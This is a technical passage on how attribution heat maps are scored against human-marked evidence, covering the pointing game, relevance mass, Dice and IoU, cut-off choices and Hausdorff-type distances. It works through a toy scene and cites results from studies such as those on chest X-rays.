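This score has several names. *Score-CAM* (2019) calls it the "energy-based pointing game" and writes the ratio as "Proportion". Other papers abbreviate the name to EBPG or EPG. CLEVR-XAI calls the score "relevance mass accuracy", and Han, Kim and Kwak (2024) call it "attribution localization" in *Respect the Model*. "Energy" here means a plain sum of values, although in physics and engineering it usually involves squares.

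Papers that use the same name for a score may compute it on different kinds of marks. *Score-CAM* uses a single box per image and excludes images in which the object fills more than half the area. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) merges the boxes around all objects of a class. Han and colleagues use exact outlines. A box usually gives a higher score than an outline because it is larger.

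Methods with the same pointing game score often differ in relevance mass. On 752 photographs, Han and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and a low-resolution version of their own method both hit the object 94.6% of the time, but Grad-CAM had a relevance mass of 0.424 and the other method 0.544. The two scores can also be far apart for a single method. In *G-CAME* (2023), the maps of D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors, peaked inside the correct box in 86% of cases but had only 18.4% of their attribution there.

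Small background values are enough to produce such a gap. Suppose a map of the example scene has the value 1 in the 20 marked cells and 0.1 in the other 380. The background adds up to 38, so relevance mass is 20/58, or 34%. Min-max scaling would subtract 0.1 from every cell and raise the score to 100% without changing the ranking of the cells. Dividing all values by a constant doesn't change the score. Comparing relevance mass is therefore fair only if every map was scaled the same way.

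#### Why one pixel is enough

If the map is first divided by its total, relevance mass is the sum of the values inside G. It is a linear function of this normalised map, and it does not change when attribution moves between marked pixels or between unmarked pixels.

A map with all its attribution on one marked pixel thus gets the maximum score of 1, the same as a map that covers the region evenly. The one-pixel map also scores 1 in the pointing game, but its rank accuracy in the example scene is only 0.05 because it highlights one of the 20 marked cells.

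Whether this is a defect depends on the marks. Rao and colleagues consider it an advantage when the marks are boxes, because boxes contain background that a model should not use. They trained classifiers to increase relevance mass and compared them with classifiers trained on other measures of agreement, some of which push for uniform attribution throughout the box. Training on relevance mass left the model free to use any part of the box, and its attribution concentrated on the object. If all the evidence people outlined is necessary, however, a score that doesn't reward coverage can't show that some of it is missing from the attribution map.

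#### Raising attribution to a power

A variant raises each value to a power p before adding:

power mass = (sum of a(i)^p over the pixels in G) / (sum of a(i)^p over all pixels).

With p = 1 this is relevance mass, and larger values of p give more weight to the strongest pixels. Suppose a map has the value 10 at one marked pixel, 1 at each of 90 unmarked pixels, and 0 elsewhere.

| Power p | Share inside the marked region |
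|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 92% |
| very large | close to 100% |

As p grows, the score approaches the pointing game, with hits averaged across tied peaks. As p approaches 0, all positive values count equally, so the score becomes ordinary precision, the fraction of highlighted pixels that people marked. Relevance mass lies between these two limits. But p is one more choice that can change the result, and the marks provide no basis for choosing its value.

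### Scores for the example scene

The table gives the four main scores, with K set to 10 for top-K intersection. If cells tie for the last places in the top K, the intersection score is the average over all ways of choosing among them.

| Map | Pointing game | Top-10 intersection | Relevance rank accuracy | Relevance mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-region map | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Shifted map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
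| Stray-cell map | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Blurred map | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The exact value for the stray-cell map is 20/21. The one-region map highlights only 16 cells, which leaves four places empty in the ranking used for rank accuracy. These count as misses here. Filling them with randomly chosen zero-valued cells would raise the score only to 0.802.

The pointing game and relevance mass agree in every row because all positive cells in a given map have the same value. Relevance mass is the probability of picking a marked cell at random when each cell's chance is proportional to its attribution. The pointing game with random tie-breaking picks at random among the cells with the highest value. In these maps, those are all the positive cells, so a cell has the same chance of being picked under either procedure. For the blurred map, both have a 20% chance of picking a marked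 cell.

The pointing game and relevance mass stop agreeing once the map's cells have different values. If one unmarked cell of the blurred map rises from 1 to 1.01, the pointing game score falls from 0.20 to 0, while relevance mass barely changes.

Three of the four scores place the one-region map above the stray-cell map, although the one-region map misses an entire person and the stray-cell map only adds a speck in a corner. Rank accuracy reverses the order, but it still gives the one-region map 0.80. The penalty for missing half of the people is mild because the score counts cells rather than separate regions.

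The shifted map scores zero on all of these statistics. None of them accounts for distance, so the map would score the same if its blocks were on the far side of the image.

### Evidence against the answer

Relevance mass uses only positive attribution, so it leaves out any evidence the model counted against its answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" to whether the two people in the example scene are looking at each other. The near person's pose counts in favour of "yes", and the far person's counts against it, though not strongly enough to change the answer. After the negative values are set to zero, the relevance mass is 1, the same as if the model had ignored the far person.

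Keeping the signs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the positive values inside the marked region add up to 6 and the negative values to −3, while outside they add up to 2 and −4.

| Treatment of negative values | Inside | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| Take absolute values | 9 | 15 | 60% |
| Keep the signs | 3 | 1 | 300% |

If the values keep their signs, positive and negative ones partly cancel in the total, and the result is no longer a share. Absolute values keep the score between 0 and 100%, but they treat evidence for and against the answer alike. They can also change the result of the pointing game, because if the strongest value in the map is negative, the peak becomes the strongest evidence against the answer. Zhang and colleagues took absolute values for the plain gradient method, so its peaks show where the output is most sensitive, in either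 direction.

A better solution would be to ask people to mark a second region containing evidence against the answer, and to compute a separate relevance mass for the negative values. This takes more work, and annotators may find it harder to say what counts against a label than what supports it.

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *IECLA*, take signed references from a model that predicts which emotion a photograph evokes, instead of asking people. They blur one region at a time, measure how far the probability of the predicted emotion drops, and subtract the average drop for comparable regions. They treat a positive result as support for the emotion and a negative one as opposition. This definition of opposition is loose, because a region can get a negative value just by contributing less than comparable regions do.

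Guo and colleagues included nine heat-map methods in their comparison, among them Grad-CAM and RISE. These methods produced maps with no negative values, so the researchers could test how well the maps ranked regions by importance but not whether they got the sign of each region's effect right. Even a predictor trained on the signed reference values reached an F1 score of only 0.37 for the sign. The reference values describe the model's behaviour, not human judgment, but the heat maps would have the same limitation if they were compared with human marks.

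### What recent papers conclude from these scores

*READ*, a 2026 paper by Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, compares attribution methods for networks that classify videos.

 They scored maps on 300 clips in which annotators had drawn boxes around people's hands and the objects they handled.

| Method | Pointing game | Relevance mass |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.86 |
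| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Random map | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Trędowicz and colleagues compare their own method, READ, with MambaLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. They conclude that MambaLRP places its peak inside the boxes more often, while READ puts a larger share of its attribution there. The pattern held for all three network sizes they tested. They don't treat either score as decisive. A map that peaks at the centre of the frame scored 0.70 on the pointing game, which they give as a reason to test faithfulness as well.

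Part of READ's advantage in relevance mass may come from a processing step that suppresses cells on which the network's layers disagree. The step makes the maps sparse. On this dataset, half of READ's attribution lies in 1.9% of the cells, compared with 6.6% for MambaLRP. Removing faint values raises relevance mass if most of them lie outside the boxes, but it does not move a misplaced peak.

Trędowicz and colleagues also apply both scores along the time axis of videos in which annotators marked when each step of a task begins and ends. The best method, READ, did only moderately better than random maps. Its highest-scoring frame fell within the marked step in 53–59% of clips, compared with 44–52% for random maps, and 59–61% of its attribution fell within the step, compared with 50%.

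*SVD-Fusion CAM* reports both scores for 859 brain scans with tumours. Its method combines a coarse map of 8 by 8 values with a finer one of 30 by 30. Pointing-game accuracy rose from 25.8% with the coarse map alone to 43.3% with the combined map, but median relevance mass rose only from 4.5% to 4.8%. The researchers conclude that combining layers mainly improves the position of the peak.

They explain this by the size of the grid cells. When software enlarges a coarse map smoothly, the highest point stays at the centre of a cell, so a tumour that lies between the centres can't contain the peak, however good the attribution method is. Pituitary tumours cover on average only 0.9 of a cell on the coarse grid, and the coarse map hit them in 7.3% of scans, compared with 27.7% for the combination. A low pointing-game score on small targets may therefore reflect the grid more than the attribution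 method. Zhang and colleagues added their tolerance to address the same problem.

Grid size doesn't explain everything, though. Two other tumour types, gliomas and meningiomas, cover a similar number of cells, but the combined map hit 23.6% of the gliomas and 75.1% of the meningiomas. The researchers suggest that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly from swelling and displaced tissue outside the outlined tumour. If so, a faithful map would score lower on gliomas.

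An agreement score alone does not show that the model focuses more on the object or that the explanation has higher fidelity. The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) draws both conclusions from a higher relevance mass.

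## Overlap scores: Dice and intersection over union

A map with all its attribution on one marked pixel has a perfect relevance mass, however much of the evidence it misses. Overlap scores fall both when a map misses marked evidence and when it highlights unmarked areas. The two common ones, Dice and intersection over union, are standard in segmentation, the task of outlining objects in images. Both compare the thresholded map T with the marked region G, so unlike relevance mass, they need a cut-off.

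### Definitions and conversion

Intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, is the number of pixels that lie in both sets divided by the number that lie in at least one:

J = |T ∩ G| / |T ∪ G| = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

Dice divides the shared pixels by the average size of the two sets:

D = 2|T ∩ G| / (|T| + |G|) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Dice equals the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. Neither Dice nor intersection over union includes true negatives, so extra empty background around the scene does not change either score.

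Each score can be computed from the other. Adding |T| and |G| counts the shared pixels twice, so |T| + |G| = |T ∪ G| + |T ∩ G|. Putting this into the formula for Dice and dividing top and bottom by |T ∪ G| gives

D = 2J / (1 + J), and in reverse J = D / (2 − D).

Dice rises whenever IoU rises, so the two scores always rank maps of a single image in the same order. Dice is higher except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. According to *Understanding the Impact of Evaluation Metrics in Kinetic Models for Consensus-based Segmentation* (2024), the largest possible gap is 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17. It occurs when IoU is 0.41 and Dice is 0.59.

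### Averages over a dataset

Dice and IoU rank methods in the same order on a single image, but they can disagree when researchers average scores over several images. This can happen when method A reaches the same moderate IoU on two images, while method B does very well on one and badly on the other.

| Method | IoU, first image | IoU, second image | Mean IoU | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
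| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Method B has the higher mean IoU, and method A has the higher mean Dice. Converting IoU to Dice raises middling scores most and scores near 0 or 1 very little, so averaging Dice favours the method whose scores vary less. Neither average is more correct, but a paper that reports only mean IoU may rank the methods differently from one that reports only mean Dice.

Researchers can also pool the pixel counts of all images and compute a single ratio. *RankSEG* (2022) recommends scoring each image separately instead. Pooling gives large regions most of the weight, as Pang and Zhao (2026) show in *From Formulas to Protocols* with 300 artificial masks. They compared one set of predictions that smoothed the masks with another that left out the small components. When IoU was averaged over images, excluding those with nothing to find, the smoothed predictions scored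 0.875 and the incomplete ones 0.689. With pooled pixels, the scores were 0.970 and 0.936, so the missing components had little effect on the result.

When both T and G are empty, the formulas give 0/0, so these images need a separate rule. Software may count them as 0, count them as 1 or skip them. In Pang and Zhao's test, where a fifth of the masks were empty, counting them as 1 instead of 0 raised the smoothed copies' score from 0.700 to 0.900.

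### Soft overlap

A soft version of IoU avoids the cut-off. Let a(i) be the attribution of pixel i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let g(i) be 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the rest. Then

soft IoU = (sum of min(a(i), g(i))) / (sum of max(a(i), g(i))).

At a marked pixel the minimum is a(i) and the maximum is 1. At an unmarked pixel the minimum is 0 and the maximum is a(i). The formula therefore simplifies to

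soft IoU = (attribution inside G) / (|G| + attribution outside G).

Relevance mass has the same numerator as soft IoU, but its denominator is the total attribution, so multiplying every value by a constant doesn't change the score. It does change soft IoU, because |G| in the denominator stays fixed. Suppose a map of the example scene has 15 units of attribution inside the 20 marked cells and 5 outside. Its soft IoU is 15/25, or 0.60. Halving every value reduces it to 7.5/22.5, or 0.33, although only the map's brightness has changed.

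This makes sense for segmentation networks, whose outputs are probabilities, because a probability of 0.25 on the right pixels indicates lower confidence than 0.75. Attribution values have no natural unit, and the choice among the usual ways of scaling them can determine the score. For the earlier map with 1.01 in the marked cells and 1.00 everywhere else, soft IoU is 1 after min-max scaling but 0.05 after division by the maximum.

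Faint background values can also add up and lower a soft overlap score. When Pang and Zhao replaced a cut-off of 0.5 with soft scoring, the smoothed copies fell from first to third among four types of prediction because they had more low values spread over the background. Many attribution maps have similar backgrounds.

If the marks are graded too, as in Mohseni and Ragan's weighted masks, using the minimum and maximum has an advantage over multiplying a(i) by g(i), another common soft formula. Two identical maps with the value 0.5 at every pixel score 1 with the minimum and maximum but only 0.33 with the product.

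### Choosing the cut-off

Hard scoring avoids the problem of units only if the cut-off is chosen sensibly. One option is to keep a fixed percentage of the pixels, which gives every method a region of the same size. The size may be wrong for the image, however, and this limits the score. The shared pixels cannot outnumber the smaller set, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger set, so

IoU ≤ (size of the smaller set) / (size of the larger set).

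In the example scene, people marked 20 cells, but keeping the top 10% highlights 40, so no map can exceed an IoU of 0.5 or a Dice score of 0.67. *AtomEx* (2026) instead adapts the size to each image by having every competing method keep as many pixels as the paper's own method highlights. This makes the comparison fair in area, but the paper's own method determines the area used for all the others.

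Another option is to keep all pixels above a fraction of the map's maximum. Papers on weakly supervised localisation, which finds objects with a classifier trained only on image labels, long used a fraction of 0.2, according to *MinMaxCAM* (2021). *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) argues that the best cut-off depends heavily on the data and the network, so a fixed one puts some methods at a disadvantage. A single extreme pixel can also raise the cut-off for the whole map. Other rules use the distribution of values. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) cuts at the map's mean, and Otsu's method finds the cut-off that best separates the values into a high group and a low group.

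Researchers with enough marked images can tune the cut-off on some of them and report the score on the others, as Rao and colleagues do for IoU. Each method then gets a cut-off that suits it, chosen without using the test images. The score depends on both the map and its tuned cut-off, so a user without marked images may not be able to reproduce it.

Reporting the best score over all cut-offs on the test images themselves is more generous. Pang and Zhao included a type of prediction with the right shape but low values. It ranked last of four at a cut-off of 0.5 (IoU 0.380) but first when they took the maximum over cut-offs (0.792). Its average over all cut-offs was the lowest of the four, so it overlapped well only within a narrow range of cut-offs, which a user would have to know in advance.

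The more settings researchers try, the more luck contributes to the best result. In *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022) compared brain heat maps with a map of affected regions compiled from 77 earlier studies. For each explanation method, they combined 17 levels of smoothing, including none, with 50 cut-offs, which gave 850 Dice scores. Smoothing was reasonable because the reference map was itself smooth. They also computed precision-recall curves, which need no single cut-off.

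#### Average precision over pixels

A precision-recall curve shows the precision and coverage of a map at every cut-off. Pixel average precision, which *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* proposes for datasets with exact outlines, is the area under this curve. Starting from the highest cut-off and moving down,

average precision = sum over cut-offs of precision × (increase in coverage since the previous cut-off).

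Suppose people marked two pixels, and a map's three highest values are 0.9 at a marked pixel, 0.6 at an unmarked one and 0.3 at the other marked one. At a cut-off of 0.9, precision is 1 and coverage rises from 0 to 0.5, which adds 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the average precision. At 0.6, coverage doesn't change, so nothing is added. At 0.3, precision is 2/3 and coverage rises by another 0.5, which adds 2/3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33. The average precision is about 0.83.

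Average precision for a single image depends only on the order of the pixels, so scaling has no effect. Like relevance rank accuracy, it therefore gives a perfect score even to the nearly uniform map with values of 1.01 and 1.00. A map with the same value everywhere scores the marked region's share of the image area, which makes average precision hard to compare between images with large and small marked regions.

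Scores that depend on the order of pixels also disadvantage methods that output a yes-or-no region, because such a region gives each pixel one of only two values. *AtomEx* reports the probability that a random marked pixel ranks above a random unmarked one. On this score, its own yes-or-no region came last among the methods that worked on its chest X-rays.

### Why small regions score lower

The same boundary error lowers overlap scores more for a small region than for a large one. The table shows the Dice score for two marked squares when the map is one pixel too wide on every side, and when it is the right size but one pixel too far to the right.

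| Marked square | One pixel too wide | Shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 20 by 20 pixels | 0.905 | 0.950 |
| 4 by 4 pixels | 0.615 | 0.750 |

Dice between a square with sides of n pixels and a copy shifted sideways by s pixels is 1 − s/n. The boundary grows in proportion to the side length, while the area grows with the square of that length, so the boundary makes up more of a small region. For the same reason, a shift sharply lowers the score of long, thin regions, even if their area is large. When Pang and Zhao moved thin shapes sideways, IoU fell to 0.5 after one pixel and to 0 after three.

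Dice tends to be lower for small regions, so a method with a mean Dice of 0.6 on tumours may mark boundaries more precisely than one with 0.8 on photographs of dogs. Agreement between annotators is a fairer benchmark than a fixed standard such as 0.7, because small size also lowers the Dice between annotators.

### Overlap in the example scene

The table gives both overlap scores and average precision for the four maps.

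| Map | Dice | IoU | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-region map | 0.889 | 0.800 | 0.810 |
| Shifted map | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Stray-cell map | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Blurred map | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Unlike relevance mass, Dice ranks the stray-cell map above the one-region map, but the difference is small because Dice also counts cells rather than regions. A map that covered the second person completely and omitted only the bottom row of the large block would also miss four cells and get the same 0.889, although it would show both people.

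Pang and Zhao created 300 pairs of predictions that tie in the same way, for scenes in which one target was five times as large as the other. In each pair, one prediction missed part of each target and the other missed the small target entirely, yet both had an IoU of 0.833. Scoring each target separately and averaging the results gives the two predictions different scores.

The shifted map gets 0 again. A random choice of 20 cells has an expected Dice score of 0.05, and highlighting the entire image gives 0.095. The shifted map has the right number of regions, in the right shapes and only a few cells out of place, yet it scores lower than these two maps, which carry no information about where the evidence is. Some versions of Dice used in weather forecasting address this by also counting nearby cells.

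The blurred map scores far below the one-region map. Researchers who care more about coverage than precision can use the F-measure,

F = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage),

which equals Dice when β is 1. The usual reading of β is that coverage matters β times as much as precision. With β = 2, the one-region map still leads by 0.833 to 0.556, and the blurred map overtakes it only when β exceeds 4.

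### Chest X-rays and a human baseline

In 2022, researchers used IoU to compare attribution maps with radiologists' outlines in the CheXlocalize dataset. According to Stanford AIMI, which distributes the dataset, the test set has 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, or tubes and pacemakers. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the first two served as the human baseline.

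The researchers tested seven attribution methods, using Otsu's method to turn each map into a region, and found that Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally did best. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24% below the human baseline and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29% below. Tuning the cut-off for each finding on separate images did not significantly change the comparison with the radiologists.

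The averages combine findings with very different results. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76% below the radiologists' for lung lesions, which are often small, but 128% above it for consolidation, where part of the lung fills with fluid or other material. A map can score higher than a radiologist only because the reference is another radiologist's outline. The radiologists agreed best on enlarged hearts, but even there their IoU was only 0.72.

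Small, elongated and irregular findings had the lowest scores. Grad-CAM's predicted IoU was 0.57 higher for the largest examples of a finding than for the smallest, and 0.43 lower for the most elongated than for the least elongated. A boundary error of a given size lowers IoU more when the region is small, which explains part of this. But the same effect applies to radiologists, and Grad-CAM fell further below them on small and complex shapes. The likely cause is Grad-CAM's coarse grid. It produced 14 by 14 values for X-rays that were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each value covered a square more than 140 pixels on a side, and its boundary errors were much larger than a person's.

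The network detected tubes and other devices very well, scoring 0.97 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but Grad-CAM's IoU for them was only 0.16. The researchers said they could not tell whether the model or the attribution method caused the low overlap.

Later papers apply the same kind of test to newer models. *XBench* (2025) covers seven models trained on pairs of images and text, and *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) tests how well multimodal language models locate the findings directly. Heat maps still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the peak of Grad-CAM fell inside the outline for 57.5% of 520 CheXlocalize findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists' points.

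Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, asks how much of the overlap comes from anatomy alone. The heart is in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a box in a fixed position can overlap an enlarged heart regardless of the model's output. Qiu draws a box around the highlighted region and counts a hit if its IoU with the radiologists' box is at least 0.1. Qiu then compares the hit rate with that of boxes of the same size in other positions, including a shifted box, a random one and one at the centre of the image.

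On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM beat the best of these alternatives for only 3 of 10 findings, and the related method CAM did so for 3 of 8. The radiologists beat it for 7 of 8, so it is possible to pass the test. The totals differ because Qiu leaves out findings that a displaced box already solves. On another set of chest X-rays, under a slightly different overlap rule, a fixed box of the size CAM produced counted as a hit for every enlarged heart.

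The radiologists' result depends on whose outlines serve as the reference. When Qiu swapped the two groups, the count fell from 7 of 8 to 4 of 8. The three baseline radiologists drew tighter outlines, with a median area 68% as large as the other two radiologists'. If two outlines have areas in that ratio, their IoU cannot exceed 0.68, even if the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. Some of the gap between the human baseline and a perfect score therefore comes from how generously people draw outlines, rather than from disagreement about where the disease is.

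## Hausdorff distance and its variants

Relevance mass and overlap scores treat near and distant misses alike. Distance scores measure how far the highlighted cells are from the marked ones, so lower is better. The best known is the Hausdorff distance, which Felix Hausdorff introduced in 1914. It is widely used in medical imaging. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* reports that competition organisers used it in 47% of 383 segmentation tasks.

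### Definition

The Hausdorff distance compares the thresholded map T with the marked region G in four steps.

1. For every highlighted cell, find the straight-line distance to the nearest marked cell.
2. Take the largest of these distances. This is the directed distance from the map to the marks, h(T, G).
3. Do the same in the other direction, from every marked cell to the nearest highlighted cell. This gives h(G, T).
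4. Take the larger of the two directed distances.

In symbols, with d(t, g) for the distance between the centres of two cells,

h(T, G) = max over t in T of (min over g in G of d(t, g)),

H(T, G) = max(h(T, G), h(G, T)).

The distance from the map to the marks is large when the map highlights something far from any evidence, and the distance from the marks to the map is large when the map highlights nothing near some of the evidence.

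| Map | Map to marks | Marks to map | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-region map | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| Shifted map | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stray-cell map | 14.14 | 0 | 14.14 |
| Blurred map | 2.83 | 0 | 2.83 |

For the one-region map, the worst cell is the far corner of the second person, at row 16 and column 16. The nearest highlighted cell is at row 6 and column 6, which is 10 rows and 10 columns away, so the distance is √(10² + 10²) = 14.14. For the stray-cell map, the worst cell is the stray one at row 20 and column 1. The nearest marked cell is 14 rows and 2 columns away, so the distance is also √(14² + 2²) = 14.14.

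The Hausdorff distance therefore does not distinguish a map that misses a whole person from one that adds a speck in a corner. The two directed distances do, because a different one is large for each map. Reporting both directions avoids this confusion and loses no information.

The shifted map does much better here than on any overlap score. Its distance is 4 because its blocks are 4 columns out of place.

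### The 95th-percentile version

A common way to limit the effect of stray cells is to replace the maximum with a high percentile. *Comparing images using the Hausdorff distance* (Huttenlocher, Klanderman and Rucklidge, 1993) deals with finding a known shape in a picture. Because part of the shape is often hidden, the paper also defines a partial distance, which is the K-th smallest nearest-cell distance instead of the largest. The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance, or HD95, applies this idea in both directions and takes the larger result.

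For the one-region map, the 20 distances from the marks to the map, in ascending order, are

0 (sixteen times), 12.73, 13.45, 13.45, 14.14.

The 95th percentile is the value at position 0.95 × 20 = 19, which is 13.45. All distances from the map to the marks are 0, so HD95 is 13.45.

For the stray-cell map, 20 of the 21 distances from the map to the marks are 0 and the other is 14.14. The 95th percentile is at position 0.95 × 21 = 19.95, which rounds to 20, and the 20th smallest distance is 0. The distances in the other direction are all 0, so HD95 is 0. HD95 separates the two maps, which the ordinary Hausdorff distance could not do.

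This works because the second person makes up 20% of the marked cells, while the stray cell makes up less than 5% of the highlighted ones. If the near person filled 9 by 9 cells, the far person would account for only 4 of 85 marked cells. The 95th percentile would then fall on the 81st distance, which is 0, and HD95 would be 0 for a map that misses the far person completely. The same problem could arise with a scan that shows a large tumour and a small one.

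HD95 can also change abruptly. If the stray-cell map had a second stray cell next to the first, at row 20 and column 2, HD95 would jump from 0 to 13.60.

Switching between Hausdorff distance and HD95 can change which method wins. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* compared the two on segmentation challenges from 2015. In one case, the algorithm ranked last of ten by Hausdorff distance ranked first by HD95.

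### Average distances

Another remedy is to average the nearest-cell distances in each direction and then take the mean of the two averages:

average distance = ½ × [(mean distance from map to marks) + (mean distance from marks to map)].

In *A modified Hausdorff distance for object matching*, Dubuisson and Jain (1994) tested 24 Hausdorff-type distances on noisy synthetic images. They preferred one based on averages, which they called the modified Hausdorff distance.

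Taking the averages over all cells in the two regions gives what is usually called the average Hausdorff distance, while taking them over boundary cells only gives the average surface distance. The choice of cells makes a large difference in the example scene.

| Map | Hausdorff | HD95 | Average, all cells | Average, boundary cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-region map | 14.14 | 13.45 | 1.34 | 1.68 |
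| Shifted map | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.70 | 2.75 |
| Stray-cell map | 14.14 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Blurred map | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0.71 | 2.11 |

The blurred map scores better than the one-region map when all cells are used, because every marked cell lies inside the blur and contributes a distance of 0. If only boundary cells are used, the one-region map scores better, because the edge of each blurred block is at least two cells from the edge of the marks.

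Both averages give the one-region map a better score than the shifted map, because missing the second person affects only 4 marked cells and the near person's 16 cells lower the average.

A less obvious fault of the average distance is that it can fall when a map gains errors, which can improve the map's rank. Suppose a map highlights ten wrong cells, each 10 cells from the marks. If it highlights ten more wrong cells, each 4 cells from the marks, the average distance falls from 10 to 7, although the map now has twice as many errors.

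Aydin, Taha and colleagues (2021), in *On the usage of average Hausdorff distance for segmentation performance assessment*, showed how often the average Hausdorff distance ranks outlines in the wrong order. They took correct outlines of the brain arteries of ten patients and added up to ten errors, one at a time, in 200 random series. A good score should get worse with every error, but the average Hausdorff distance misplaced at least one outline in 179 of the series. In one series, it ranked the outline with ten errors above the one with three.

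Aydin and colleagues propose a balanced version, which divides both sums of distances by the number of marked cells, so extra highlighted cells can no longer dilute the average. With this version, the number of series with a mistake fell to 52. In the example scene, it gives 1.34 for the one-region map, 2.70 for the shifted map, 0.35 for the stray-cell map and 3.54 for the blurred map. The blurred map now ranks last because its 80 unmarked cells all add to a sum that is divided by only 20.

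#### A version with a tolerance

The normalised surface distance is the fraction of all boundary cells, from both regions, that lie within a chosen tolerance of the other region's boundary. Unlike the other distance scores, it runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. With a tolerance of two cells, the stray-cell map scores 0.97, the one-region map 0.86, the blurred map 0.63 and the shifted map 0.38. With a tolerance of three cells, the blurred map scores 1 and the shifted map 0.63. The tolerance should therefore be based on the application. For example, it could be the largest error that a radiologist would consider harmless.

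### Empty regions

The Hausdorff distance between a region and an empty set is undefined, because the empty set has no cells to measure to. A thresholded attribution map is empty if all its values are below a fixed cut-off. Grad-CAM can also return a map of all zeros, because it sets negative values to zero.

Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024), in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, examined how 11 open-source tools handle an empty region. Most return infinity, an error or "not a number". One returns 0, the score of a perfect match, and another returns an arbitrary positive number. Podobnik and Vrtovec recommend infinity when one region is empty and 0 when both are.

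A single infinite value makes the mean over a dataset infinite, so researchers often substitute a fixed penalty or the largest distance possible in the image, or leave the image out. *Fully Automated Thrombus Segmentation on CT Images*, for example, does not report HD95 for scans in which the network predicted nothing. Leaving images out favours methods that fail completely on some images. If method A has distances of 10 and 10 on two images, and method B has a distance of 8 on the first and an empty map on the second, B has the better average, 8 against 10.

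### Pixel spacing and image size

Unlike overlap scores, Hausdorff distances have units. If every cell of the example scene became a block of 2 by 2 pixels, all the Hausdorff distances would double, although the maps would look the same. Distances in pixels can therefore be compared across papers only if the images have the same resolution.

Medical images come with a physical pixel size, and software that computes the Hausdorff distance has to use it. One of the tools that Podobnik and Vrtovec tested ignores it, and on mammograms with pixels 0.07 millimetres wide, it overestimated the distance by more than a metre on average.

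Pixels that aren't square can also change the ranking of the maps. If the cells of the example scene were 1 millimetre wide and 3 millimetres high, the one-region map would have a distance of 31.6 millimetres and the stray-cell map 18.4. The marked cell nearest to the stray cell would then belong to the second person, who is further away in columns but much closer in rows.

Photographs have no physical scale, so a natural solution is to divide the distance by the image's diagonal, the largest distance possible. In the example scene the diagonal is 26.87 cells, so a distance of 14.14 cells becomes 0.53. But this makes the score depend on empty background. If a wider shot enlarged the grid to 40 by 40 cells without moving the people further apart, the same error would score 0.26.

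### Differences between software tools

Podobnik and Vrtovec found that the 11 tools mostly agree on the ordinary Hausdorff distance, apart from the one that ignores pixel size. They disagree much more on HD95, which they compute in three different ways. Some take the larger of the two directed percentiles, others pool all the distances and take one percentile, and one tool averages the two directed percentiles.

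The three rules can give very different results for the same map. Suppose a map highlights only the near person, widened by two cells on every side as in the blurred map.

| Rule for HD95 | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger of the two directed percentiles | 10.63 |
| Percentile of all distances pooled | 2.83 |
| Average of the two directed percentiles | 6.73 |

Pooling hides the person missing from the map because the map's 64 highlighted cells outnumber the 20 marked ones. The four missed cells are 20% of the marked cells but less than 5% of the 84 pooled cells. Attribution maps often highlight far more pixels than people mark, so pooling is a poor choice for them.

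On 80 pairs of tumour outlines, resampled to 1-millimetre pixels, the tool that averages gave HD95 values 37 millimetres lower on average than the reference tool. Podobnik and Vrtovec warn that a researcher could get a statistically significant improvement just by switching tools, and they advise naming the tool and its version. All 11 tools also measure between cells of a grid, which limits their precision. *MeshMetrics* (2025) instead represents the regions as meshes, which don't have to follow the grid.

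### Why attribution maps are a hard case

Huttenlocher and colleagues compared shapes, and medical researchers mostly compare outlines of organs and tumours. Such regions are usually compact, and a distant piece is a real error. A thresholded attribution map may instead consist of hundreds of separate dots, especially if a gradient method produced it.

If a researcher keeps the top 10% of pixels in a 224 by 224 attribution map, about 5,000 remain highlighted. A single one in a corner far from the marked evidence can determine the Hausdorff distance. HD95 ignores up to about 250 distant pixels, but a scattered map can easily have more.

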